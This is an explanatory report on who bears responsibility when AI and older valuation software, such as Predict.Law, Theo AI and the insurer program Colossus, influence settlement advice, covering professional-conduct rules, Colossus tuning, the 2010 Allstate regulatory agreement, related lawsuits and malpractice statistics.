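# Who is responsible when AI recommendations shape litigation and settlement decisions

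## Who takes part in a litigation decision informed by AI

Lawyers, insurers and their clients use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide how to handle legal disputes. Some tools estimate what a claim is worth or how likely it is to succeed. Others suggest the next procedural step or draft the papers for it. An *AI recommendation* is any output of these tools, such as a settlement figure or a chance of winning, that proposes or strongly suggests a choice in a dispute.

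A person nearly always makes the final choice, but that person may rely on a number from a company's software, follow a policy set by a law firm or insurer, and report to a senior lawyer who has seen neither the number nor the file. If the choice turns out badly, it is not obvious who should be held responsible. Courts have dealt many times with lawyers who filed AI-written papers citing nonexistent cases. They have said far less about AI advice on settlement, although most civil claims in the United States settle before trial. Much of the public information about settlement tools comes from the companies that sell them.

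### One injury claim, from intake to settlement

Emily Roberts is a fictitious client in a product demonstration that Pat Wilburn, chief executive of the start-up Predict.Law, gave in January 2026 to a group at CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics. CodeX's *Predict.Law* (2026) contains the transcript. In the story, a driver working for Walmart injured Roberts in a road accident in Miami-Dade County, Florida. She has broken ribs, a bruised lung, and a damaged disc in her lower back with nerve damage.

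An AI recommendation can affect such a claim before any lawyer has spoken to the client. Predict.Law offers firms a web form that, according to Wilburn, emails the firm an estimated value a minute after a prospective client leaves the site. One lawyer told the company that an email about a $173,000 lead would be reason to drop everything, call the client and send out an engagement letter. A low estimate presumably makes a firm less eager to take the client, and people the firm turns away may never learn that an estimate influenced the decision.

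If the firm takes the case, a lawyer or assistant uploads up to ten documents, each up to a hundred pages long. The software extracts the facts that affect the case's value, including the county, the injuries, and whether the driver was working. It scores the injuries' present impact and lasting impairment on a scale derived from American Medical Association guidelines. It estimates any missing medical bills or lost wages from the rest of the file. About ten seconds later, it returns its estimate of the most likely award, $133,000 for Roberts, and a list of similar past cases with a similarity score for each. Wilburn said the system draws on more than 20,000 cases, roughly 70% of them verdicts and 30% published settlements.

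The $133,000 assumes that Roberts wins. Wilburn was open about this: current versions do not predict liability, meaning whether the defendant is legally at fault. A full *case valuation* needs that missing term. In its simplest form it is

value = (chance of winning × likely award) − costs.

Suppose taking the claim to trial would cost $15,000. If her lawyer puts the chance of winning at 80%, the claim is worth $91,400. At 50%, it is worth $51,500. An offer of $70,000 looks poor on the first estimate and generous on the second, and the software does not help choose between the two estimates.

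Theo AI, another start-up, sells predictions that include the chance of winning. According to Legaltech Hub's *Theo Ai*, the user picks a legal category and supplies the complaint, a statement of facts and a set of case factors. The system first returns a quality score, which indicates how accurate the prediction is likely to be. It then gives a success rate, a range of recovery and the number of similar cases used to produce them. The user can run it again when new evidence arrives. The company sells to in-house lawyers at large corporations, and litigation funders also use the tool, so in a claim like Roberts's the more likely user would be the defendant or a funder.

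Patrick Ip, Theo AI's co-founder, put its accuracy at 95.6% in Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026). NextView, an investor in the company, gives 85–95% and mentions tests on public settlements of securities cases. These are vendor claims, and their meaning depends on how accuracy is defined. A predicted success rate might count as accurate if it picks the winner, and a predicted range might count if the settlement falls inside it, which is easy to achieve with a wide range. Securities class actions are also unusually convenient to test on, because a court has to approve the settlement and the terms become public. A Miami injury lawyer can therefore conclude fairly little from a good score on those cases.

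Once a case has an estimated value, Predict.Law can generate a demand letter, the opening request for payment to the other side, and automatically include that value and the most similar precedents. It can also produce a 25-page report for the client, the opponent or a lender. Software has also begun to suggest what to do in court if the insurer refuses the demand. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026) describe products, usually called agentic AI, that take in a matter, research it, draft motions and choose their own next steps. Meyers is chairman of the US law firm Akerman, and Adler is its director of AI governance.

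The insurer has its own estimate. Insurers have used valuation software for decades, and the best-known program is Colossus. Wilburn's sales pitch relies partly on the fact that a plaintiffs' firm sees perhaps 50 cases a month, while a large insurer can look back over hundreds of thousands. Eventually one side makes an offer that the other is willing to discuss, and Roberts has to decide whether to settle.

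### What each participant controls and knows

| Participant | Controls | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Client** | Whether to accept an offer | Her injuries, her needs and how much risk she can stand; often nothing about the tool |
| **Practitioner**, the lawyer or claims handler who receives the recommendation and acts or advises on it | What goes into the tool, and whether to follow what comes out | The file, but little about how the tool reaches its figure |
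| **Supervising partner**, the senior lawyer with authority over the practitioner | Review, staffing, approval of larger settlements | Usually a summary of the case, less often the output itself |
| **Organisation**, the law firm, insurer or corporate legal department that chooses the tool | Which tool to buy, how many cases each person handles, how freely staff may depart from its figures | The contract with the vendor, and its own past results if it keeps them |
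| **Vendor**, the company that builds or sells the tool | The data, the method, the way results appear on screen | How the tool performs across many cases; about Roberts, only what the firm uploaded |

Nobody in the table has both the file and the error rates. Roberts's lawyer may know that Roberts would make a nervous witness, but has no way to learn how often the software's estimates are off by half. The vendor may know the error rates but doesn't have the file. There may also be two vendors, since Theo AI's product runs on other companies' language models, including Google's Gemini.

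The Predict.Law home screen adds up the estimated value of every open case, $11.6 million in the demonstration, because a managing partner had asked for a way to track revenue against targets. So the firm uses the same estimate to advise Roberts and to forecast its own business. This gives the firm a stake in the estimate that Roberts does not share, though it need not distort the advice.

Clients also bring AI recommendations of their own. Robert (2026) reports in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that more people now ask an AI system for legal guidance before they work with a lawyer. A client such as Roberts might arrive with a chatbot's figure already in mind, and her lawyer would then have to persuade her to raise or lower it.

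When someone at the CodeX session asked about wrong predictions that lead to malpractice claims, Wilburn answered that Predict.Law is "a decision support tool for licensed attorneys" and does not make legal decisions autonomously. This is a fair description of who takes the final action, but it also places all the professional risk on the practitioner.

### The duties that already apply

In the United States, a lawyer's duties come mainly from state rules of professional conduct, which most states have based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation. These rules bind lawyers, but not software companies or claims handlers without a law licence.

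The client decides whether to settle. Under Model Rule 1.2(a), a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter" (reproduced in Colorado Supreme Court committee papers, 2026). Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain enough for the client to decide, and Rule 2.1 requires independent professional judgment and candid advice. If Roberts's lawyer tells her only that the computer valued her claim at $133,000, the lawyer has arguably satisfied neither rule. She also needs to know that the figure assumes she wins, and how likely the lawyer thinks that is.

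Rules 5.1 and 5.3 cover supervision. Under Rule 5.1, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another must make similar efforts to keep that person within them. A supervisor is responsible for someone else's breach only if they ordered or ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Rule 5.3 applies the same duties and limits to help from non-lawyers. Meyers and Adler point out that in 2012 the ABA changed "Assistants" in the rule's title to "Assistance", and that the accompanying comments covered services delivered through technology. They still think the rule fits agentic systems poorly, because such a system has "no license to lose" and acts across a whole workflow.

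Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a court rule, whoever signs a paper filed in federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them. A judge can impose a sanction, or penalty, on a lawyer who signs without checking. The rule covers only papers that go before the court, so it does not apply to the demand letter to the insurer or the conversation in which Roberts is advised to take the money.

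In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to Gan's summary of the opinion in *The AI Accountability Reckoning*, a competent lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, and uncritical reliance on its output can lead to inaccurate advice. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a tool that summarises contracts. A lawyer who has tested the tool by reading a sample of the contracts and comparing them with its summaries need not read every contract in the full set.

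Under the opinion, lawyers also may not leave advising clients or negotiating their claims to a generative tool alone. They must consult the client when the tool's output will influence a significant decision; the committee's example was evaluating likely litigation outcomes. On that reading, Roberts's lawyer should tell her that software is shaping the advice about the offer. The underlying duties in Rules 1.4 and 2.1 would apply even to a purely statistical valuation model, which arguably is not generative AI and so falls outside the opinion.

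State bars were still building on Opinion 512 in 2026. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) lists litigation outcome prediction among the tools that lawyers now routinely encounter, and cites the ABA opinion for the principle that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. A later ABA opinion, number 523, covers the terms on which lawyers take on clients. Olson's *ABA opinion addresses client rules in engagement letters* (2026) reports that a lawyer may restrict a client's own use of AI, for instance to protect privilege, but that the committee warned against terms that force settlements. The Colorado committee's papers for July 2026 also contain an ABA proposal for a new comment to Rule 1.4, so the guidance on communicating with clients may change from what Opinion 512 set out.

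Several states have gone further. In January 2026, Colorado became the first US jurisdiction to write AI into its rules of professional conduct, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under the amended rules, lawyers who use technology "directly or indirectly" may have to answer for a resulting breach, and relying on it does not reduce their duty of independent judgment. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies more directly to valuation. It says competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategic decisions as well as catch fabricated results, with more oversight the more autonomy the system has. California's guidance is less strict than the ABA's about telling clients. A lawyer must *consider* disclosure, which may be appropriate where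 AI materially affects decisions.

Florida may take a stricter approach. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) describes a proposed opinion that would direct lawyers never to let AI agents negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. A Florida Bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026, with final approval unlikely before spring. The opinion would still allow lawyers to negotiate in person using the software's number, which is more common and harder to police.

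### Why a citation is checkable and a settlement value is not

Nearly all of these duties consist of reviewing the AI's output, which requires something to compare it with. A lawyer can check a citation by searching for the case in a legal database, which shows within a minute or two whether the case exists. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument takes longer but is ordinary legal work. The opponent and the judge can do the same checks, which is a large part of why false citations have produced so many rulings. Gan cites a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which held about 380 decisions on AI fabrications in early October 2025 and 684 two months later.

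A lawyer can check parts of a valuation in the same way. Predict.Law links its precedents to court dockets and, in some cases, to the jury's verdict sheet, so the lawyer can confirm that a case is real and that the software reports the award correctly. The lawyer can also check whether the injuries are comparable. Wilburn called one $175,000 precedent "spot-on" for Roberts, but in the transcript the damaged disc in the precedent is C4-C5, in the neck, while hers is L4-L5, in the lower back. Perhaps he misspoke, but a lawyer would want to find out before citing the case in a demand letter.

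The $133,000 estimate is hard to check. If Roberts settles for $90,000, no jury will decide what her claim was worth. Even if she goes to trial and wins $60,000, that does not prove the estimate wrong, because $133,000 was only the most likely value. Other people's settlements would help, but the parties usually keep them confidential. Theo AI, marketing its product in Legal IT Insider's *Start-up Corner*, says that "settlement data is sealed" and presents its research dataset as the way around this. Tools that rely on verdicts instead learn from the minority of disputes that did not settle, which may differ from the rest in ways that affect their value.

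Errors of this kind show up only across many claims. If a tool gives each of 200 claims a 70% chance of winning at trial and about 140 win, its percentages deserve some trust. But most of the 200 will settle, and no one learns who would have won a settled claim. The estimate can also influence the result it is supposed to predict. Roberts's lawyer opens at $133,000, the insurer bargains from there, and a settlement not far below that figure then seems to confirm the estimate.

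The ABA committee approved sampling for contract summaries, where a lawyer can read some of the contracts and compare them with the summaries. This does not work for settlement valuations, because past settlements show only what people agreed to, not a correct value to compare with the tool's figure. Lawyers can only check the inputs and precedents, add their own estimate of the chance of winning, and judge whether the total is sensible. An experienced injury lawyer may do this well, but a junior who uses the tool to save time on a heavy caseload may not.

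### Responsibility dilution and the accountability gap

Suppose Roberts accepts $40,000 and later learns that the software missed her nerve injury because nobody had uploaded the medical record that mentioned it. The associate trusted the figure because the firm had approved the tool. The partner signed off because the associate had reviewed the case. The firm bought the product because it trusted the vendor's claims, and the vendor expected a licensed lawyer to check everything. Each of them did a little less because others were involved. This is an example of *responsibility dilution*, in which each person's sense of responsibility, or their actual share of it, weakens as more people and systems contribute to a decision.

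An *accountability gap* exists when harm has occurred and nobody can in practice be made to answer or pay for it. Dilution of responsibility can occur without such a gap, and vice versa. Roberts's firm might accept that it failed her and compensate her in full, in which case responsibility was diluted but there was no gap. Or she might have hired a lawyer working alone, who knew that the advice was nobody else's, and still recover nothing because she cannot prove that she would have done better by refusing the offer. Closer supervision helps with dilution but may do nothing about an accountability gap. According to a Bloomberg Government commentary, *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), the ABA's AI task force said in its second-year report that it expected courts to work out step by step whether the developer, data provider or lawyer is at fault. Some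 claimants will therefore have to bring cases before the law is settled.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the dilution of responsibility as the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He proposed asking of each individual whether their act or omission contributed to the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than blaming nobody or automatically blaming the person at the top. Those questions apply well to Roberts's case. The associate contributed by not uploading the record, and could have known better. The partner's ignorance is an excuse only if a reasonable partner would not have asked.

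In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a device only if they can know and control how it behaves. The makers and operators of a system that learns cannot fully predict what it will do, so in some cases it will be unjust to blame any of them. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. His argument applies only loosely to AI recommendations. Roberts's lawyer could not have predicted the $133,000 but was free to disregard it. The argument applies more closely to an agentic system that chooses and drafts a motion before anyone reviews its work.

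The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the reverse, that people are blamed too readily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Whether a practitioner is in that position depends on what they could have checked and what they were free to do. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing could have looked it up, so it is hard to give them the sympathy that Elish's operators deserve. The term is a much better fit for a claims handler who is expected to keep settlements close to the software's figure and cannot see how the software arrived at it.

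## Colossus, the software that priced injury claims for insurers

When a claim like Emily Roberts's reaches an American insurer, a claims handler, known as an adjuster, investigates it and negotiates the settlement. Since the 1990s, many adjusters have used Colossus, a program that recommends how much to pay for an injury. Colossus provides the longest record of software influencing settlements. The evidence in this section concerns what insurers paid, not what lawyers filed in court.

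According to *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), Colossus began in Australia, where a government insurer was losing money in 1988 and asked a software company for a system to reduce its claims payments. By 1996, a merger had made Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) the vendor. The best-known Colossus customer was Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers. Mark Romano had been Allstate's top Colossus expert before he joined a consumer group and co-wrote *Low Ball*, so he knew the program firsthand but was writing as an advocate.

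### How an injury became a dollar range

The adjuster first reads the medical records and picks the injury profiles that fit from about 600 in Colossus. The adjuster then enters the treatments, medications, tests and hospital stays, along with a prognosis code that records whether the patient has recovered or still needs care. About 10,000 rules convert these entries into "trauma severity points", which run from zero to hundreds of thousands. These figures come from the agreement between Allstate and state regulators attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010).

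A curve then converts the points into dollars. The dollars cover only general damages, meaning pain, suffering and other losses that come without a bill. Allstate had 119 regional curves, because similar injuries settle for more in some places than in others. The adjuster types in everything else and the program does the arithmetic:

recommendation = (general damages + bills and lost wages) × (1 − claimant's share of fault) − offsets.

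Offsets are sums the insurer may deduct, such as money it has already paid. Suppose Roberts's points convert to $40,000, her bills and lost wages come to $30,000, the adjuster thinks she was 10% at fault, and the offset is $3,000. The recommendation is then $60,000. Romano and Hunter explain that Colossus treats this figure as the top of a range and usually sets the bottom 20% lower, here at $48,000.

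The injury codes that adjusters enter can greatly change the valuation. Romano and Hunter describe insurers training adjusters to look for evidence that a damaged disc was pressing on the spine, and to enter a soft-tissue injury if they did not find it, even where doctors had diagnosed a herniated disc. If that change cut Roberts's general damages from $40,000 to $8,000, the top of her range would fall to $31,200 without any malfunction in the program.

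Rick Wagner, a Colorado personal injury lawyer, points out in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) that Colossus did not learn, adapt or act on its own. People wrote its rules, and the same entries give the same answer until somebody changes a rule or a curve. Researchers in the 1980s counted such "expert systems" as AI, but today's models learn their own patterns from data. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise with Colossus, because CSC and its customers could in principle trace any figure back to a rule and an entry. Claimants could not, and for a long time the authorities couldn't either. A New York insurance official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators".

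### How insurers set the level of payment

Insurers could adjust the curves, a process they called tuning. An insurer that bought Colossus first asked experienced adjusters to agree on values for a set of hypothetical claims. It then ran a sample of its own settled claims through the program and compared the results with what it had actually paid. The key measure was the payment rate:

payment rate = total paid ÷ total recommended.

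At a rate of 1.00, the top of the Colossus range matches what the insurer has been paying. Romano and Hunter describe how an insurer could aim for 1.25 instead, which would cut all recommendations by 20%. A claim that used to settle for $10,000 would then produce a recommendation of $8,000.

There is good evidence that savings on this scale were a selling point. A national class action, *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, produced millions of pages of company documents, and Romano and Hunter quote from those the court made public. John Tyler, CSC's director of Colossus services, testified that at one point a number of customers had saved about 19% to 19.8% on average. An earlier owner of the program had projected that Allstate would save about $308 million. According to an internal Allstate memo, Colossus was tuned to about 20% below what the company's regional offices had been paying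 on average.

Lower payments can be fair. Allstate had found that its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the rest of the industry's payments, so it may have been overpaying some claimants. But a uniform 20% cut reduces accurate estimates as well as inflated ones.

Insurers periodically updated the curves with recent settlements, which could then make the cut look correct. If an insurer told its adjusters to follow the reduced recommendation and they paid $8,000 on those former $10,000 claims, the payment rate would be 8,000 ÷ 8,000, or 1.00. The program would seem perfectly tuned, but only because the insurer was comparing its estimate with payments based on that estimate.

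The choice of claims in the sample also mattered. Some insurers left out jury verdicts, which Romano and Hunter consider the best evidence of what a claim is worth. Their view seems too strong, since the few claims that reach a jury may be unusual. Still, an insurer that leaves out its most expensive outcomes will get lower recommendations, whatever its reason.

The *Hensley* defendants settled in 2009, so no court ruled on these practices. Romano and Hunter put the payments to class members at over $400 million, while Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race* gives $293 million for class settlements over Colossus. Either amount is by far the largest anyone paid over the program.

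### Assistance and substitution

The insurers replied that people, not Colossus, decided what to pay. In PropertyCasualty360's *Claims Software Cited in Bad Faith Suit* (2003), Tyler called the program "a tool to assist adjusters". He said that it priced only general damages and that adjusters had to weigh the remaining factors. Allstate's adjusters did consider matters outside the program, including whether witnesses were credible and whether the accident had caused the injury.

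Wagner thinks calling a tool "advisory" resolves very little. He distinguishes *assistance* from *substitution*. A tool assists when the person using it understands its limits and can question and override its conclusions. It substitutes when its output effectively determines the result, even if somebody reviews that output. Few organisations adopt substitution as a written policy. Wagner argues that it develops through heavy caseloads, performance metrics and office practices that make disagreeing with the tool slow, costly or bad for a career. Even without such pressure, people may give automated advice too much weight, a tendency called automation bias.

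His main example is an imaginary health insurer whose software flags claims for extra scrutiny. Company policy tells adjusters to review each flagged claim independently. In practice, they have too many claims and their managers judge them on efficiency. A flagged claim is also delayed or refused unless the adjuster explains in writing why the software should be ignored, while following the software requires no explanation.

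The *Hensley* documents contain examples of both arrangements. In 1999 a representative of another insurer, Westfield, took notes on how different companies used Colossus. At St. Paul, adjusters made the decision. Ohio Casualty took what the industry called the "hammer" approach, under which adjusters had to use Colossus on eligible claims and stay within its range. Only a manager could waive these requirements, although settlements made on the first call were exempt. According to notes from a user-group meeting, Ohio Casualty also tied Colossus goals to compensation. These are a competitor's notes, not company policies, but they suggest that Colossus assisted adjusters at one insurer and largely replaced their judgment at another. That supports Wagner's view that the organisation's rules matter more than the software.

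Allstate was somewhere in between, giving adjusters discretion but expecting them to use little of it. The same memo that described the 20% reduction said adjusters could pay above the Colossus range if the amount was within their authority, but it also told managers they would find that staff wanted to stay within or below the range in most cases.

Some adjusters also disagreed with the software less openly, by changing how they described the injury. Insurance Services Office, which sold a rival program, wrote in a paper for potential customers that the initial savings of about 20% tended to shrink to between 1% and 7%. It blamed adjusters who had learned which answers would raise the recommendation to the amount they needed to settle. Many of them reportedly said they knew how to "outsmart Colossus". The company promised that its own program would record every attempt to do this and could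 alert a supervisor. It had a product to sell, but its account is plausible. It complicates the insurers' reply, because these adjusters kept their discretion while the file would show them appearing to agree with the software.

Wagner argues that a company cannot treat a system's output as somebody else's act if it chose the system, set its parameters and built it into daily work. Under Colorado negligence law, a foreseeable intervening act generally does not free the original wrongdoer from liability. An adjuster's predictable deference to the software would therefore not protect the insurer.

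This works well for his imaginary health insurer, where delayed treatment makes an injured person worse, but it is harder to apply to a low settlement offer. Roberts is claiming against the other driver, whose insurer in most states owes her no general duty to make a fair offer. An insurer's own policyholders are in a stronger position because it owes them a duty of good faith. This is why so much of the Colossus litigation involves uninsured and underinsured motorist cover, under which people claim from their own insurer when the driver at fault has too little insurance or none.

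### The 2010 agreement with Allstate

In March 2009, regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York opened a joint examination of how Allstate handled injury claims. Their examiner spent more than 8,500 hours reviewing over a million pages of documents and data on nearly two million claims, and interviewing more than 40 current and former claims staff. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that 45 states shared in the resulting settlement, while Romano and Hunter say 47.

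The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims", but they concluded that Allstate's management needed to supervise its use of Colossus more closely, particularly how it selected claims for tuning. They found no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. In its announcement, carried in the Daily Herald's *Allstate settles exam matter, creates $10 million education fund*, the company stressed the finding on underpayment and described the software as an aid to adjusters.

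That finding deserves less weight than Allstate gave it. The examiners had planned a third phase to read individual claim files, but the lead regulators decided it was unnecessary, so nobody compared the medical records with the codes that adjusters had entered. The agreement acknowledges this limit and makes no finding about the payment of any particular claim. Romano and Hunter add that the examiners never tried to interview Romano, who had been responsible for the tuning.

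The regulators found that Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and resolved over 90% of those within its "Evaluation Range". A senior employee, the Evaluation Consultant, set this range, which was separate from the Colossus range, after reviewing the file and discussing it with the adjuster. The adjuster then negotiated within it unless new information came up. The regulators found no evidence of a policy requiring staff to settle within a range of the Colossus figure. Allstate could therefore truthfully say that a person had set the value. But that person was often not the one negotiating with the claimant, and the regulators did not report how much the consultants' ranges differed from the software's.

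Allstate agreed to pay $10 million. None of it was for claimants. It went into a fund to train the regulators' own staff to examine claims software, apart from $50,000 to each of the four lead states towards their expenses. Allstate also agreed to change its practices:

- It would tell injury claimants that it might use Colossus, in a letter describing the recommendation as "only one factor among many".
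- It would not require staff to settle claims based solely on the Colossus value, or reward them for settling above or below it.
- It would follow a written procedure for tuning, audit that procedure, and audit whether staff had entered claim data accurately.
- It would record its reasons whenever it declined a new version of the program.

The regulators could check compliance each year until the agreement ended in December 2015.

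These terms put every new duty on the organisation and none on the vendor or individual adjusters, which fits Wagner's account of where responsibility belongs. But the duties are limited. A ban on settling "based solely" on the software still allows a policy of relying on it heavily. According to Romano and Hunter, the ban on incentives did not cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. The tuning procedure aims for a payment rate as close to 1.00 as possible, with a correction if it falls below 0.98 or rises above 1.02. As the $8,000 example shows, a company that has already reduced its payments can pass that test.

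Claimants also got little information they could use. Roberts learned from the notice only that a program might be involved. Romano and Hunter wanted insurers to hand over the "consultation", the Colossus report that lists the entries behind a recommendation. With it, Roberts could have seen whether the adjuster had recorded her nerve damage or put part of the blame on her. The Consumer Federation of America, Romano's employer, also objected that the agreement kept the examination materials confidential.

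### What the courts decided in Truong and Kosierowski

Wagner cites two cases on Colossus, *Truong* and *Kosierowski*, and says that courts treated the use of such systems as a question of organisational responsibility. Neither case fully supports this claim.

In *Truong*, Allstate policyholders in New Mexico brought a class action in 1999, alleging that Allstate had programmed Colossus to underpay them, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. The trial judge framed the common question in terms very close to Wagner's, asking whether Allstate had breached its duty to its policyholders "by delegating adjustment to [Colossus]."

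The New Mexico Supreme Court never answered that question. The Act exempts conduct that a regulator has "expressly permitted", and Allstate argued that the state's insurance superintendent had permitted Colossus. After the suit began, the superintendent ordered a routine examination of Allstate's claims handling. The sample included at least 48 insurance claims in which Allstate had used Colossus, and the examiner noted no problems. Two lower courts accepted that this amounted to permission and barred the claims under the Act.

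Writing for a unanimous court in *Truong v. Allstate Insurance Co*, Daniels (2010) reversed the lower courts. The examination report did not mention Colossus, and failing to notice a problem is not express approval. Permission must also come before the conduct and appear in a public document. The court sent the case back without deciding whether Allstate had underpaid anyone, whether adjusters had real discretion, or whether using Colossus in this way was unlawful.

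The opinion helps Wagner in a smaller way. The policyholders accepted that using a computer for calculations is not unlawful in itself, but they objected to how Allstate used the results. Daniels agreed that the difference matters. Even if the superintendent had approved Colossus in general, a jury could still have had to consider whether Allstate's use of it was unfair. An insurer in New Mexico therefore cannot assume that approval of a tool covers every use of it. The examiner also said in his evidence that he had not tested whether Allstate paid the right amount on any claim. The multistate examination ten years later had the same omission.

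*Kosierowski* is weaker support because Allstate won, so the case cannot show that courts hold insurers responsible for their software. Barbara Kosierowski sued Allstate in Pennsylvania for bad faith in handling her underinsured motorist claim. Katz (1999), in *Kosierowski v. Allstate Ins. Co*, granted Allstate judgment without a trial because Kosierowski had not produced enough evidence of bad faith for a jury to consider.

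In a similar, more recent dispute, a Colorado policyholder named Austin Benson challenged Allstate's use of Mitchell Decision Point, a program that reprices medical bills. He argued that it broke a state rule against deducting certain discounts and payments. Claims Journal (2020) reported that a federal judge in Denver had refused to give Benson summary judgment, the second such setback for that argument in a year. The ruling denied Benson a win before trial but did not approve the program. Wagner's principle that the organisation answers for its software remains a reasonable prediction from ordinary negligence law, though these cases did not establish it.

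### Insurers' valuation tools in 2026

Over 70% of insurers reportedly still use Colossus, according to Daniel Ivtsan in Insurance Thought Leadership. He gives no source for the figure, and he works for Steno, which sells AI tools to lawyers. The newer products he describes use large language models, which can read medical records, police reports and deposition transcripts without an adjuster first turning them into codes. He names CLARA Analytics, Shift Technology, DigitalOwl and Wisedocs as vendors, and says Allstate and Chubb are among the insurers building their own tools. Adoption may be shallower than this suggests, since he also cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that 78% of property and casualty insurers use generative AI but only 4% have scaled it meaningfully.

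*AI and Damages* (Countiss, Tipper-McWhorter and Farish, 2026), a paper for Texas lawyers, describes how such a tool values a claim. The insurer gives the model records, demands and results from past cases, and the model compares them with the new case and produces a settlement range. The paper reports that insurers regard this range as more objective than an adjuster's own judgment, and that this sometimes limits how far adjusters can go beyond it. If so, this is substitution in Wagner's sense. However, the paper's source for this is a law firm's blog, and nothing like the *Hensley* documents is public yet for these tools.

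The most important change may be how information enters the system. A Colossus adjuster had to read the file and choose the codes, so at least one person had looked at the medical records before the software produced a number. The adjuster could also change the entries slightly if the number seemed unfair. A model that reads the file itself can catch a nerve injury that a busy adjuster would have missed. But the adjuster may then see the recommended range before forming a view of the claim, and has fewer ways to contest it without telling a supervisor.

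Training on past settlements brings back the old tuning problem in a form that is harder to see. Writing about mediation, Countiss and colleagues warn that a model may undervalue claims from groups who historically settled for less because they were at a disadvantage. Regulators have begun to look for this. By early 2026, at least 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted a model bulletin that calls for written governance programmes, notice to consumers when AI affects decisions, and bias testing, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. But bias tests compare one group with another, so they would probably not detect a tool that valued everybody's claim 20% too low.

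Claimants' lawyers now have similar tools, such as EvenUp, which pools settlement data from more than 2,000 firms. In January 2026 the start-up Mighty launched an AI agent to negotiate injury settlements for consumers. If both sides use software, a claimant has a second estimate to compare with the insurer's, though both may be wrong.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known suit over an insurer's algorithm, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, is about health coverage, not settlement. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it had used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. They say that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the prediction, and that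 about nine in ten of the denials patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without having to question Medicare's rules. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

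If the plaintiffs prove their account, they will have shown that the tool replaced human judgment at a large insurer, where staff were nominally in charge but under pressure to follow it. The contract theory could also help policyholders claiming from their own insurer, if the policy promises that a person will assess the claim. It offers little to someone like Roberts, who has no contract with the other side's insurer.

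The evidence of error in UnitedHealth's case also doesn't apply to settlements. A patient whose care UnitedHealth stops can appeal, and the reviewer uses written criteria to decide whether the patient was entitled to that care. The reversal rate describes only the people who appealed, who may have had the strongest cases. A settlement has no written criteria for the right amount, and Roberts would normally sign a release giving up any further claim before she received the money.

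## Why clients seldom recover for bad settlement advice

Once Emily Roberts has signed a release, she can still sue her own lawyer over a low settlement. She would have to prove that the lawyer fell short of ordinary professional care and that proper care would have left her better off. American clients have rarely managed this. Nearly all the evidence concerns settlement advice that lawyers gave without AI, but the same rules would apply to a lawyer who took a settlement figure from a program.

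### How often clients sue, and how often they win

*Settlement Malpractice*, a 2019 University of Chicago Law Review article by University of Oregon law professor Michael Moffitt, contains the fullest count. It won a national prize for the year's best article on dispute resolution (Reilly, *Congratulations to Michael Moffitt, Winner, AALS ADR Section Best Article of 2019*).

Moffitt searched the court opinions reported in eleven states between 2008 and 2017 and counted 16,741 malpractice cases. He and his research assistants found 125 (0.75%) in which a client complained about a lawyer's handling of settlement. Iowa and Wisconsin had none. Moffitt could tell how 100 of these cases ended. Lawyers won 84, clients won nine, and the other seven settled or probably did.

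He also collected 7,911 published disciplinary decisions from ten states. About 1.5% of them involved settlement, and nearly half of those came from Oregon. Some of these settlement cases had little to do with the quality of legal advice. One Wisconsin lawyer told a client for years that a settlement was nearly final, although he had already forged the client's signature on the cheque and kept the money.

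Moffitt acknowledges that reported opinions miss many claims, including those that clients abandoned, judges dismissed early or insurers paid quietly. He still considers the comparison sound because he sees no reason why complaints about settlement would end without a reported opinion more often than other complaints against lawyers.

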